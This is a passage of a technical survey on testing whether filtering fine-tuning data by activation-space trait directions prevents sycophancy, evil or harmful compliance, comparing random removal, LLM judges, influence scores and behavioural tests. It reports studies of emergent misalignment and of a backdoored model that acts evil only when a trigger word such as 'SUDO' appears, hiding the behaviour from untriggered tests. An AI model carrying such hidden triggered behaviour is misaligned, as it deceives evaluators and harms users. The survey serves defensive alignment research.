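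To test for this, developers can draw a vector of length 1 at random, rank the examples by their projection on it, and remove as many as the original filter did. The mean projection of the kept data on this vector will fall too, as the previous section showed, so the relevant comparison is how often the trait appears in the behavioural test. If the trait's frequency falls as much as it did after filtering by v, the filter's success does not depend on what v represents. Several random vectors are better than one, because a single vector may happen to lie close to v.

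An unrelated trait direction is a stricter comparison than a random vector. For a sycophancy filter, developers might build a humour direction using the same model to write the prompts, the same kind of instruction to produce the responses, and the same judge to rate them. The humour direction will then contain many of the incidental features that this procedure adds to any direction, which a random vector mostly lacks. If removing humorous responses reduces sycophancy as much as removing sycophantic ones, those shared features may explain the result. Enthusiasm would be a poor choice of unrelated trait because sycophantic responses are often enthusiastic. A useful first check is whether the sycophancy direction and the comparison direction have a low cosine similarity.

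Developers can also rank examples by simple properties of the text. Paulo and colleagues removed examples by length and by training loss, and neither predicted misalignment well. They then had a language model rate the examples on properties such as how wrong and how overconfident the advice was. Both ratings were moderately correlated with influence, but removing examples by rating changed misalignment less than removing them by influence score. These comparisons rule out some simple explanations for why certain examples matter more, but Paulo and colleagues still do not know the reason.

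### Training on the flagged examples only

If the flagged examples cause the trait, a model trained only on them should show it. Kowal and colleagues found that training on the top 10–20% of their examples could make a model considerably more evil than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the full dataset produced an evil score near 1, and the selected examples produced one about ten times as high.

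This run also needs a random subset of equal size for comparison. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model on a random 5% of their bad advice, about 295 examples, it became slightly more misaligned than when they used all 5,900. Any filter would therefore have appeared to find the cause of the misalignment. The useful evidence came from comparing selections. Training on one selected 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on another 5% gave only 20%.

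A flagged-only run shows that the flagged examples are enough to produce the trait, but not that they are necessary. In the career dataset, even the least influential examples made the model misaligned when it trained on them alone. To claim that filtering prevented a trait, developers have to show that the kept data does not produce it.

### Removal by true labels

In experiments with synthetic data, researchers usually know which examples are bad, so they can remove those examples directly and see what a perfect filter would achieve.

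A filter that removes only some of the bad examples may achieve very little. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with 6,849 ordinary chats, and 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Epifano then deleted random subsets of the bad examples, keeping the number of training steps the same. Deleting a quarter of them lowered the rate to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from zero with three training runs per condition. Deleting half lowered it to 26.3%, a relative cut of only 8%.

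The true-label run shows that removing 1,712 bad examples at random from this dataset would not have helped. A developer who removed 1,712 examples using a trait direction and saw no improvement therefore can't conclude from that result alone that the direction was poor. A filter has to at least beat the random-removal run, and the true-label run shows how much improvement accurate labels would give at the same cutoff.

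Some bad examples do more harm than others, so a filter can outperform true labels if it finds the most harmful ones. Every example in the career dataset was bad, so true labels could not have ranked them, yet removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment by about 5 points. If the labels cover all the bad examples and the developers remove every one, a filter has much less room to improve on the labels.

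### Removal by an LLM judge

The simplest alternative to a trait direction is to have a language model read each example and rate it. A trait direction is worth using if it prevents more of the trait than the judge does, or prevents as much at a lower cost. Xiao and Aranguri compared both with LESS, a method that matches the gradients of training pairs with those of known harmful responses. They removed the top-ranked pairs at three cutoffs and measured how often the retrained model complied with harmful requests:

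| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Trait direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| LLM judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

The model trained on all the data complied 7.63% of the time. Filtering by the trait direction gave the best result in the table, but only at the largest cutoff. At 3,000 pairs it was clearly worse than filtering with the judge, although it cost far less to run.

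The judge's rubric also matters, because comparing a carefully built direction with a judge that uses a hastily written rubric is weak evidence about either method. Xiao and Aranguri's judge rated how toxic each response was, while the behaviour they wanted to prevent was compliance with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. They also tried a rubric that covered both toxicity and instruction-following, and concluded that the added criterion introduced noise. For filtering, though, this rubric gave slightly lower compliance than the toxicity rubric at 3,000 and 12,000 pairs (3.17% and 3.52%), and higher compliance only at 30,000 (4.25%).

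### Choosing the score and the cutoff

In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, a different method performed best at each cutoff. If they had tested only the 3,000-pair cutoff, they would have recommended the LLM judge, and at 12,000 they would have recommended gradients. The gradient method also got worse when they removed more data, from 3.10% at 12,000 pairs to 5.78% at 30,000. They suggest that gradients become noisy for pairs that have little in common with the target behaviour. The additional 18,000 pairs may also have included some that taught the model to refuse.

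Developers should therefore test several cutoffs, with a random-removal run at each. The random-removal runs also give a rough idea of the noise, since their results varied by 1.5 percentage points even though they targeted nothing. The three filters at 12,000 pairs were only 0.8 points apart, which is too close to tell which was best.

Comparing against the random-removal run also makes the headline result smaller, though it remains strong. Compliance of 2.86% is 63% lower than in the full-data run and 57% lower than in the run that removed the same amount of data at random.

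If developers try many cutoffs and report only the best one, part of the apparent benefit will be luck. To avoid this, they can fix the cutoff in advance, or choose it with one set of test prompts and report the result on another. There may be no natural cutoff in the data. When Paulo and colleagues sorted their examples by influence and trained a separate model on each tenth of the ranking, misalignment declined gradually, although not at every step. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of a model trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth was about 20 points below.

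The scores should come from the model that the developers intend to train. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with influence scores from Qwen and Llama models, the results were generally worse than with OLMo's own scores. On some datasets, rankings from two different models were negatively correlated, while rankings from separate training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. These scores were based on gradients, but projections also depend on how a particular model represents text, so the same caution probably applies to them.

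### Projection scores compared with influence functions

Kowal and colleagues give the most direct evidence on how well projection scores work for choosing examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the four half-bad datasets described earlier, using LoRA for one pass through the data. They then removed different fractions of the most or least influential examples and retrained. An LLM judge scored each model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy.

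They compared four ways of ranking the examples: the vector filter, the projection difference, ordinary influence functions, and a new method called Concept Influence. Like influence functions, Concept Influence uses gradients and an approximate Hessian, but it estimates each example's effect on the projection along v instead of on the probability of a particular answer. It is a fuller version of the calculation in the previous section because it doesn't replace M with the identity matrix.

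Removing the highest-scoring examples generally lowered the trait score. For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The projection scores often did well when the bad data resembled the test questions and poorly on faulty arithmetic, but not always. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference beat influence functions on all four datasets, including arithmetic. For both traits in Llama, influence functions did worse than the methods based on v. Developers cannot assume that the methods will rank the same way for a different model or trait.

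Concept Influence is slow. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. That is about as long as ordinary influence functions took and eight times as long as the projection difference. It also requires a full-data run before filtering, because Kowal and colleagues calculated its gradients on answers from the fine-tuned model. They chose these answers from those the judge had already scored for the trait, so the gradient-based methods used information about the test that the projection scores did not.

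Kowal and colleagues also filtered OASST1, a real dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, about 2–3% of which are toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part. They avoided the newer Qwen2.5 base model because it already followed instructions well, which would have hidden any gain from training. They measured that gain with MTBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions over several turns of conversation.

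| Model | Evil score (0–100) | MTBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.5 | 38 |
| All the data | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by vector filter | 0.8 | 67 |

By the formula for the share prevented, the vector filter avoided 1.5 of the 1.8 points that training added, or 83%, and the model followed instructions just as well. However, the filtered model also trained on 95% less data. Kowal and colleagues found that the evil score rose with the amount of training data, so a model trained on a random 5% might also have scored well below 2.3. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction came from which examples were kept and how much from training on fewer of them. The equal MTBench scores don't resolve this, since a random 5% might have been enough to teach the model to follow instructions. Training also added less than 2 points on a 100-point scale, which makes filters hard to compare.

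### A test with known bad documents

Epifano cites a test that included both random removal and removal by true labels, so readers can see how much the choice of comparison matters. The researchers mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign chats, ranked all 12,000 with several methods, removed the top 6,000 each time, and retrained. They then sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, and GPT-4o judged how many were misaligned.

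The probe in this test is close to the vector filter. The researchers trained a logistic regression to separate the activations of responses that show the behaviour from the activations of responses that do not, and ranked documents by their projection on the resulting direction. The activation method instead scored documents by how fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on them. A document scored high if this change was in the same direction as the change on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

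| Removal method | Bad documents removed | Misaligned answers | Cut from unfiltered | Cut from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.72% | – | – |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% | 26% | – |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% | 35% | 13% |
| Activation | 67.6% | 6.14% | 67% | 56% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% | 86% | 81% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels | 100% | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |

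Compared with the unfiltered model, EK-FAC cut misalignment by 35%:

(18.72 − 12.15) / 18.72 = 0.35

Compared with random removal, it cut misalignment by only 13%:

(13.94 − 12.15) / 13.94 = 0.13

Random removal alone accounts for 4.78 of the 6.57 points by which misalignment fell. It barely changed the ratio of bad to benign documents, so its effect must have come from the smaller dataset or from chance. The remaining 1.79 points are few enough that chance might explain them too. The probe's result is much more robust, since the reduction it achieved only falls from 86% to 81% when random removal is the baseline.

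The LLM judge did better than the probe and matched the true labels, so a trait direction was not the best available filter for this dataset. But risky financial advice is easy to recognize by reading it, and the researchers' filters, including the judge, were much less effective on most behaviours that a model learns from ordinary training data.

The table also shows why developers cannot judge a filter by how many bad documents it finds. EK-FAC removed more bad documents than the activation method (70.8% compared with 67.6%), yet the model trained on its kept data was misaligned about twice as often (12.15% compared with 6.14%). The activation method may have removed the documents that did the most harm. Epifano's deletion experiment fits this explanation. After Epifano deleted half of the bad medical examples at random, a third of the remaining data was bad and misalignment had hardly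 changed. About a third of the data left by the activation method was also bad, but misalignment was less than half the rate after random removal. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and training settings were different.

Paulo and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they mixed bad career advice with an equal amount of good advice. Given a random bad example and a random good one, WildGuard scored the bad one higher 99.98% of the time, and EK-FAC did so 91.71% of the time. Yet removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC scored highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the fifth that WildGuard scored highest, even though EK-FAC's fifth contained fewer bad examples. In the finance test, EK-FAC had found more bad documents than a method that worked better. Developers who judged the filters by detection accuracy would have chosen the worse one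 in both tests, and only the retrained models' answers showed which had worked better.

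## Building behavioural tests that do not depend on the filter

A behavioural test does not use v directly, but it can still depend on shared ingredients, which are things that developers use both to build the filter and to measure the outcome. For example, if the same LLM judge helps to build the trait direction and scores the retrained model's answers, its mistakes about the trait affect both the direction and the scores.

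Independence from the filter is therefore a matter of degree. A projection on v shares every ingredient with the filter. A sycophancy test written by people who had never heard of the filter would still share the idea of sycophancy, because the filter and the test have to concern the same trait. The test needs to replace the ingredients that could produce a good result even if the trait had not been reduced.

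### What the filter and the test can share

The filter and the behavioural test usually both start from a short description of the trait. If that description covers only one form of the trait, both will miss the others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the responses used to extract their sycophancy direction into three forms: validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct criticism of a problematic view, and accepting a premise without challenging it. Emotional validation was rare at every checkpoint, which they attribute partly to the extraction prompts. A filter based on such a direction could leave emotional validation in the data, and a test based on the same description might contain few questions that elicit it. Developers can avoid this by asking someone who has not seen the description to write another one, or by using a published test that defines the trait differently.

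A test that reuses the extraction prompts may measure the model where filtering helped most. A direction retains some of the subject matter of its prompts, so the filter may work best on training examples about those subjects. New questions reduce this problem, but they will probably resemble the extraction prompts in style and topic if the same model writes both from the same description. Prompts from real users are a better replacement.

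The rubric defines what the judge counts as the trait, so a mistake in it can affect both the choice of responses that define v and the final scores. The judge also has its own biases, such as a tendency to rate long answers as more flattering. Developers have to replace both the rubric and the judge, because replacing only one leaves the other's errors in place.

The choice of layer matters less, but it can still bias the test. Researchers often choose the layer where steering has the largest effect. If they measure that effect on the test prompts, they fit the filter to the test. The bias should be small when they choose among only ten or so layers, and choosing the layer with a separate set of prompts removes it.

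The last thing the filter and the test might share is v itself. Even a behavioural test can depend on v if developers use it to pick the prompts, for example by keeping those on which the unfiltered model had the highest projection onto v. They should instead choose prompts by their source or by the unfiltered model's behaviour, and fix the selection before they see the filtered model's answers.

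### One judge for the filter and the outcome

When a filter and a behavioural test share a component, it is most often the judge. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) built its directions with the standard procedure of Chen and colleagues, in which a judge selects the responses to average. For each trait, the judge chose from 1,000 responses on each side.

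To measure the outcome, they collected 10 answers to each of 20 evaluation questions and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to score them for the trait. They name no other judge, so they appear to have also used it to select the responses that define the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the same model as their main judge.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues state that their 20 test prompts do not overlap with the extraction prompts. Perin and colleagues mention 20 questions for extraction and 20 for evaluation but do not state whether the sets overlap. Neither study filtered training data, so the shared judge is not a flaw in a filtering result. But developers who adapt the procedure for filtering will use the same judge to build the filter and to test it unless they change one of them.

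An invented example shows how this can bias a result. Suppose the judge's sycophancy score depends on two features of an answer, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.7 × agreement with false claims + 0.3 × warmth

The judge is more likely to pass warm responses when selecting examples of sycophancy, so v partly represents warmth. The filter removes warm training examples, and the retrained model becomes less warm:

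| Model | Agreement | Warmth | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data run | 40 | 60 | 46 |
| Filtered run | 40 | 30 | 37 |

The score falls by 20%, although the model agrees with false claims exactly as much as before. A comparison with a random-removal run doesn't reveal the mistake, because random removal leaves the data about as warm as before. People who checked only whether the model agreed with a false claim would find no difference.

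The size of the bias depends on how much the judge influenced v. In this procedure, the judge only decides whether a response passes a threshold. If nearly all the responses pass, v would be almost the same without the judge, and most of the warmth in v would come from the instructions. A judge that rejects half of the responses has much more influence. Developers can check how much the judge influenced v by computing v with and without the selection step and comparing the two directions.

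### How Xiao and Aranguri tested their filter

Xiao and Aranguri used some of the same ingredients in their filter and their behavioural test, and kept others separate. They wanted to prevent OLMo 2 7B from complying with harmful requests that come with a harmless formatting instruction. To build their trait direction, they had xAI's Grok write 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories, and added one to three formatting instructions from a list of 12 they had written themselves. They then sampled 100 answers to each request, with and without the added instructions, from the model before and after preference training.

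GPT-5-mini scored these answers for toxicity from 0 to 100. Xiao and Aranguri kept a request only if the later model's answer with the formatting instruction scored above zero and the other three kinds of answer all scored zero. Only 150 requests qualified. For each one, they ran two answers through the earlier model, a harmful one from the later model and a harmless one from the earlier model, and subtracted the activations. They averaged the 150 differences to get the direction, then used it to rank all 378,341 preference pairs.

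They tried three changes to the data, retraining from the earlier model each time. The first removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs. The second kept those pairs but swapped their labels, so that training favoured the response previously marked as rejected. The third removed every pair with a response written by any of four over-represented source models.

| Change to the preference data | Pairs affected | Harmful responses | Reduction |
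|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.63% | – |
| Remove top-ranked pairs | 30,000 | 2.86% | 63% |
| Swap labels on top-ranked pairs | 30,000 | 1.66% | 78% |
| Swap labels on random pairs | 30,000 | 4.96% | 35% |
| Drop four source models (main direction) | At least 99,004 | 2.33% | 69% |
| Drop four source models (variant ranking) | At least 92,622 | 1.17% | 84–85% |

Swapping labels worked better than removal, but swapping them on a random 8% of pairs also cut harmful responses by 35%. This random swapping also lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 72.5% to 68.5%, so it probably weakened preference training as a whole. Targeted swapping produced 67% fewer harmful responses than random swapping.

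The largest reduction, 84% in the web version of the study and 85% in the paper, came from a variant of the method that scores each pair by its closest match among the 150 differences instead of by their average. Using the main direction led to a different set of four source models, and dropping those reduced harmful responses by 69%. Each choice removed at least a quarter of the dataset. Less than 2% of each source model's accepted responses were among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, so nearly all the removed data was outside that group. Removing the same amount of data at random would show how much of the reduction came from training on less data.

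The test prompts are the best feature of the design. All 120 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The direction came from requests that Grok wrote, so the filter could not have succeeded by matching the test prompts' wording.

However, GPT-5-mini had four roles in the study. It scored the answers used to choose the requests that defined the direction. It picked the test prompts by judging whether the request in each candidate was harmful. It served as the rival filter, rating the toxicity of the responses in every preference pair. It also scored the outcome, counting a response as harmful if its rating was above 50. The instructions for these ratings were very similar, and each used a scale from 0 (safe) to 100 (extremely harmful).

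These roles bias the results in different ways. If GPT-5-mini tends to miss some kind of harmful answer, the direction may miss it too, the test prompts may not bring it out, and the final score will not count it. The reported 63% could then be too high. The comparison with the rival filter is probably biased in the rival's favour, because that filter removed responses that GPT-5-mini rated as toxic, and the same model then counted the toxic responses in the test. The trait direction still did better at 30,000 pairs, and the shared judge is unlikely to explain that lead.

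Xiao and Aranguri also used the same 120 test prompts to choose the layer. They tried steering the earlier model at layers 16 to 26 and chose layer 20, where steering raised harmful responses from 0% to 29%. Layer 19 worked about as well, so this choice probably made little difference, but choosing the layer on a separate set of prompts would have removed the doubt.

### Why a second direction is a weak check

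Developers might extract a second trait direction and measure the retrained model's projection onto it instead of testing behaviour. This removes v from the measurement, but it is hard to find a direction that is different enough from v to be independent and still represents the trait.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a direction depends on the prompts used to compute it. The study examined whether models represent being evaluated, which isn't a character trait, but it also computed directions as differences between average activations. Noël wrote six ways to frame a task as an evaluation and six ways to frame it as ordinary use. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing, with the same task text in both, gave 36 directions for each of ten small models.

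Two directions with the same framing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions with different framings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the framings.

If these figures carry over to character traits, a second direction that uses new questions with the old instructions is practically the same vector as v. Its projection will fall for the same reasons. A second direction with new instructions may have little in common with v, but its projection can still fall automatically. In the simple case from earlier, where removing the top 10% of examples lowers the mean along v by 0.195 standard deviations, the mean along a second direction w falls by

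cos(v, w) × 0.195

With a cosine similarity of 0.37, the projection on w falls by 0.07 standard deviations. This happens whatever the two directions have in common, even if it is a preference for long responses. If the projection does not fall, the filter may have failed, or w may represent something else.

The standard extraction procedure should be less sensitive to framing than Noël's single-framing directions because it averages over five pairs of instructions. Noël's results support this kind of averaging, since adding framings made comparisons between models substantially more reliable, while adding tasks hardly helped. Directions that all steer a model can still represent somewhat different versions of a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and each direction significantly increased evil in at least two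 of those formats, but the dialogue direction had no clear effect on stories (3.7 points on a 100-point scale, p = 0.064).

Removing a misalignment direction extracted from a different dataset can make a model more misaligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on bad medical advice, and 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.30%. Removing a direction they had extracted from the same base model after training on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04. The insecure-code direction would therefore not have been useful for checking a filter for medical misalignment.

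### Judges from another developer and human ratings

A simple improvement is to score the outcome with a judge from a different developer, using a rubric written by someone who hasn't seen the first rubric. The judges may still make the same mistakes, because developers train their models on similar data and sometimes on each other's outputs. Human ratings are needed to find these shared mistakes.

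Li and colleagues checked their main judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in both ways. It scored answers for evil from 0 to 100. On 200 answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human scores. On 1,000 answers, their average correlation with scores from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was also 0.60. Li and colleagues consider this good evidence of reliability. This level of agreement seems enough for comparing averages over many prompts, but it still allows considerable systematic differences between judges.

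Xiao and Aranguri report better agreement on a simpler task. One person labelled 500 answers, half of which GPT-5-mini had classified as harmful and half as clean. The person's labels matched the model's on 90.6% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.81.

Even with this level of agreement, the size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain. GPT-5-mini labelled half of the checked answers harmful, but over 90% of answers in the real test were clean, so errors among clean answers matter most. If 2% of the answers labelled clean were harmful and all the harmful labels were correct, the true rates would be about 9.5% for the full-data run and 4.8% for the filtered run, a reduction of 49% instead of 63%. Xiao and Aranguri report only the overall agreement, so readers cannot tell how the 47 disagreements were split between harmful and clean answers.

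Human raters should see a sample of answers from every comparison run without knowing which model wrote them. A judge can agree with humans equally often on two models and still make different errors on each. For example, it might miss subtle sycophancy in the filtered model and overcount obvious praise in the unfiltered one. Developers should therefore use the human ratings to compare the runs directly as well as to check the judge.

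### Tests that need no judge

When a trait shows up in a small number of fixed answers, developers can read the model's probabilities for those answers directly. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, used this method to test whether models pick up a preference for an animal from data that doesn't mention it. They instructed a model to favour an animal and had it write number sequences or solutions to maths problems. They then removed any example that mentioned the animal and trained another copy of the model on the rest.

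To measure the preference, they wrote N = 50 prompts such as "What is your favorite animal?" and calculated the probability that the model's reply would begin with the animal's name:

P(trait) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_v P(v | promptᵢ)

In this formula only, v stands for a spelling of the name, with or without a capital letter or a leading space. If a spelling has several tokens, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The calculation uses no sampling or judge, so it always gives the same result for the same model. It can also detect a change from 0.1% to 0.5%, which would take thousands of sampled answers to measure well.

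In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, training on the maths solutions raised the average probability of the favoured animal by 13.3 percentage points. Training on solutions from a model without the instruction had almost no effect. Yanagisawa and colleagues also measured the probability throughout training and found that it often rose sharply and then fell. Testing only the final model can miss such a spike. Developers release the final model, but if the trait came and went during training, a slightly longer or shorter run might have produced a different result.

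The same method can work for sycophancy. A prompt can give a factual question with options A and B, and have the user favour the wrong one. Developers then read the probability of each letter and should report the wrong answer's share of their combined probability, as well as its raw probability. Suppose the wrong answer has a probability of 2% and the right one 8% before filtering, and each has 1% afterwards because the model now tends to start with a longer explanation. The raw probability of the wrong answer has halved, but its share has risen from 20% to 50%.

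Forced choices are similar, except that developers record only which option the model picks. Many published tests use this format, so developers don't need to write the questions. Perin and colleagues used several of these tests to check a method that edits a model's weights to add or subtract a trait. The results moved in the expected direction in 11 of 12 cases.

The size of the measured effect differed greatly between the tests. When Llama 3.1 8B was instructed to be sycophantic, subtracting the trait cut the sycophancy score GPT-4.1-mini gave it from 92 to 15 out of 100. In the forced-choice tests, which involved users' opinions on language-technology research, philosophy and politics, the same edit lowered sycophancy by only 3 to 8 points. Even before the edit, the model scored 3.6 out of 100 on ordinary open questions but 83 to 95 on the forced choices. Neither result is wrong, because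 the prompts were very different, but a developer who had run only the open questions would have concluded that the model was hardly sycophantic.

Both methods restrict what the model can say, and a model that picks the right letter may still flatter users in conversation. Tasks in which the model acts can detect some of what these methods miss. In the Dictator Game that Sun and Zhang used, the outcome is a number of dollars, so nobody has to interpret the model's tone. For sycophancy, developers could give the model a program with a bug, have the user insist that the faulty part is correct, and ask the model to prepare the program for release. Automated tests would show whether the model had fixed the bug. Developers would also need to run the task without the user's false claim, because the model might fail through lack of skill. A realistic task also makes the model less likely to recognize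 that it is being tested.

### Prompts near to and far from the training data

The choice of prompts affects the result as much as the method of scoring. Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. They tested them on 822 prompts from real users, which they had chosen because a model with evil instructions could give a harmful answer to each. For every prompt they measured how far its activation in the untrained model was from the average activation of the training prompts:

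distance = 1 − cosine similarity

The further a prompt was from the training data, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and used the best layer for each model, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. For the three advice datasets, the nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may explain part of the pattern. This tendency was not strong for the insecure-code dataset.

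Models that were only instructed to be evil did not follow the same pattern, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. The trait direction used for filtering usually comes from instructed models, but the trait that developers want to prevent comes from training. The direction can therefore represent the instructed trait well without indicating where the trained one will appear.

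If developers use only distant prompts, even the model trained on the full data may show too little of the trait for any filter to reduce it noticeably. Nearby prompts alone show whether filtering prevented the trait in situations the training data covers, but not whether it prevented a broader change. Developers need both kinds and should report the results separately. They can use activations to sort the prompts without making the test circular, provided they do so before scoring any answers.

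A difference in format also adds to the distance between a test prompt and the training data. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment on a standard set of questions fell by 52.5% on average. Some test prompts should therefore use the same format as the training data. Small changes in wording can matter too. Adding random tokens to the end of a question changed the average evil score of the answers by more than 50 points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring versions, so developers should ask each question in several ways.

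Xiao and Aranguri tested mostly prompts like those in which they had first noticed the behaviour. All 120 consisted of a harmful request followed by a formatting instruction, usually in brackets. They also tried the retrained models on 10 prompts with two instructions from a wider range, and saw the same general trends. On more natural prompts, they report only that the unfiltered model showed the behaviour. The 63% reduction is therefore good evidence about harmful requests with formatting instructions, but weaker evidence about harmful requests in general.

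### Testing for side effects

A filter can prevent a trait and still make the model worse in other ways, such as by removing examples that teach useful skills or changing how the model handles dangerous requests. Tests for these effects are usually independent of the filter because they measure something other than the trait.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) show why capability tests alone are not enough in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They studied preventative steering, which adds a trait direction to the activations during fine-tuning, so that training puts less pressure on the weights to encode the trait, and removes the direction before testing. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) and varied the strength of the steering.

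Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 2.1 points within any series, and the answers remained coherent. But Qwen2.5-7B complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench 72.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on the hallucination data, and 4.4% of the time with the strongest steering. Hallucination fell much less than compliance did, so a developer who measured only knowledge, coherence and hallucination would have missed the method's largest effect.

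In that case the side effect was an improvement, but steering against sycophancy had mixed effects, and the safety tests gave conflicting results. Llama-3.1-8B complied with more HarmBench requests (11.9%, up from 8.2%) but with fewer of the unsafe requests in XSTest (about 6.5%, down from 8.5%). In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on HarmBench did not change, while compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, and a different model judged each benchmark, so some of the conflict may be noise. Filtering is a milder intervention than steering, but their advice to use several safety tests still applies, because sycophancy and refusal both involve how far a model goes along with its user.

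XSTest also contains safe requests that sound dangerous, which Xiao and Aranguri used to measure unnecessary refusals. Preference training had raised the model's accuracy on maths problems from 53.8% to 72.5% and its instruction-following score from 65.2% to 70.9%. Filtering lowered neither score. Swapping the labels, by contrast, reduced maths accuracy to 68.2% and raised refusals of safe requests from 6.8% to 11.2%. Swapping random pairs did almost as much damage, so most of the damage came from reversing labels rather than from the choice of pairs.

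Developers should also test for the opposite of the trait. A filter for sycophancy removes responses that agree with the user, including some that agreed because the user was right. The retrained model might then contradict correct statements or withhold deserved praise. A good test includes both users who are right and users who are wrong, and measures how often the model agrees with each group. A model that simply disagrees more often will do better with users who are wrong but worse with users who are right.

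### What each test still shares with the filter

| Test | Shared with the filter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on v | Everything | Likely to fall whether or not filtering worked |
| Projection on a second direction, with new questions only | Trait description, instructions, rubric, judge, layer | Almost the same vector as v |
| Projection on a second direction, with new instructions | Trait description, and often the rubric, judge and layer | Hard to interpret, whether it falls or not |
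| Open questions, with the same judge and rubric | Trait description, rubric, judge | Rewards the removal of anything the judge mistakes for the trait |
| Open questions, with a new rubric, another developer's judge and human ratings | Part of the trait description | Different judges can make the same mistakes |
| Probabilities of fixed answers | Trait description, if the developers write the questions from it | Covers only the start of an answer |
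| Published forced-choice questions | The trait itself | May measure a different form of the trait |
| Tasks in which the model acts | The trait itself | Each task covers a narrow situation and needs a control for skill |
| Capability and general safety tests | Usually nothing | Do not measure the trait |

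## Reading cases where projection and behaviour disagree

After filtering, developers can measure both the retrained model's projection on v and how often it shows the trait in a behavioural test. Suppose that a measure counts as having fallen only if it is clearly lower in the filtered run than in the random-removal run. Either measure can then fall without the other:

| Projection | Behaviour | What may have happened | Next test |
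|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Filtering prevented the trait, or the trait now appears only in some contexts | Prompts that resemble the flagged examples |
| Falls | Does not fall | The trait does not depend much on v, or v partly measures something else | A new direction from the filtered model, and a benign run |
| Does not fall | Falls | The test does not bring out the trait, or the projection is high for another reason | Other system prompts, realistic prompts, and a benign run |
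| Does not fall | Does not fall | The filter missed the harmful examples, or the data never added the trait | Flagged-only and true-label runs |

The evidence that projection and behaviour can disagree comes from experiments on steering, on chains of models, and on fine-tuning in general. None of these experiments filtered training data by a trait direction, so they don't show how often the two disagree after filtering.

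### Both fall

Projection and behaviour often agree. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models to act evil only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the word "SUDO". Half of the 1,000 training examples had the trigger and a malicious response, and the other half had no trigger and an ordinary response. They extracted an evil direction with Chen and colleagues' procedure and compared one model's projections with an LLM judge's scores for how evil its answers were. Higher projections went with higher scores.

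This evidence is only correlational, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. It also comes from comparing a trait switched on with one switched off. Filtering may change a trait much less, and measures that agree on large differences can still conflict when the differences are small.

The same experiment shows that good results on both measures can be misleading. Without the trigger, the projection and the evil score stayed near baseline, and the model refused 97% of malicious requests. With the trigger and a prompt written to suit an evil character, it gave usable harmful instructions 95% of the time. Both measures depend on the prompts used, so developers who tested without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

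A model can also acquire a conditional trait without anyone planting a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and benign chats. On a standard set of questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then made the questions look more like the training data by adding a system prompt that asked for each answer as a Python string. The misalignment rate rose to 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%.

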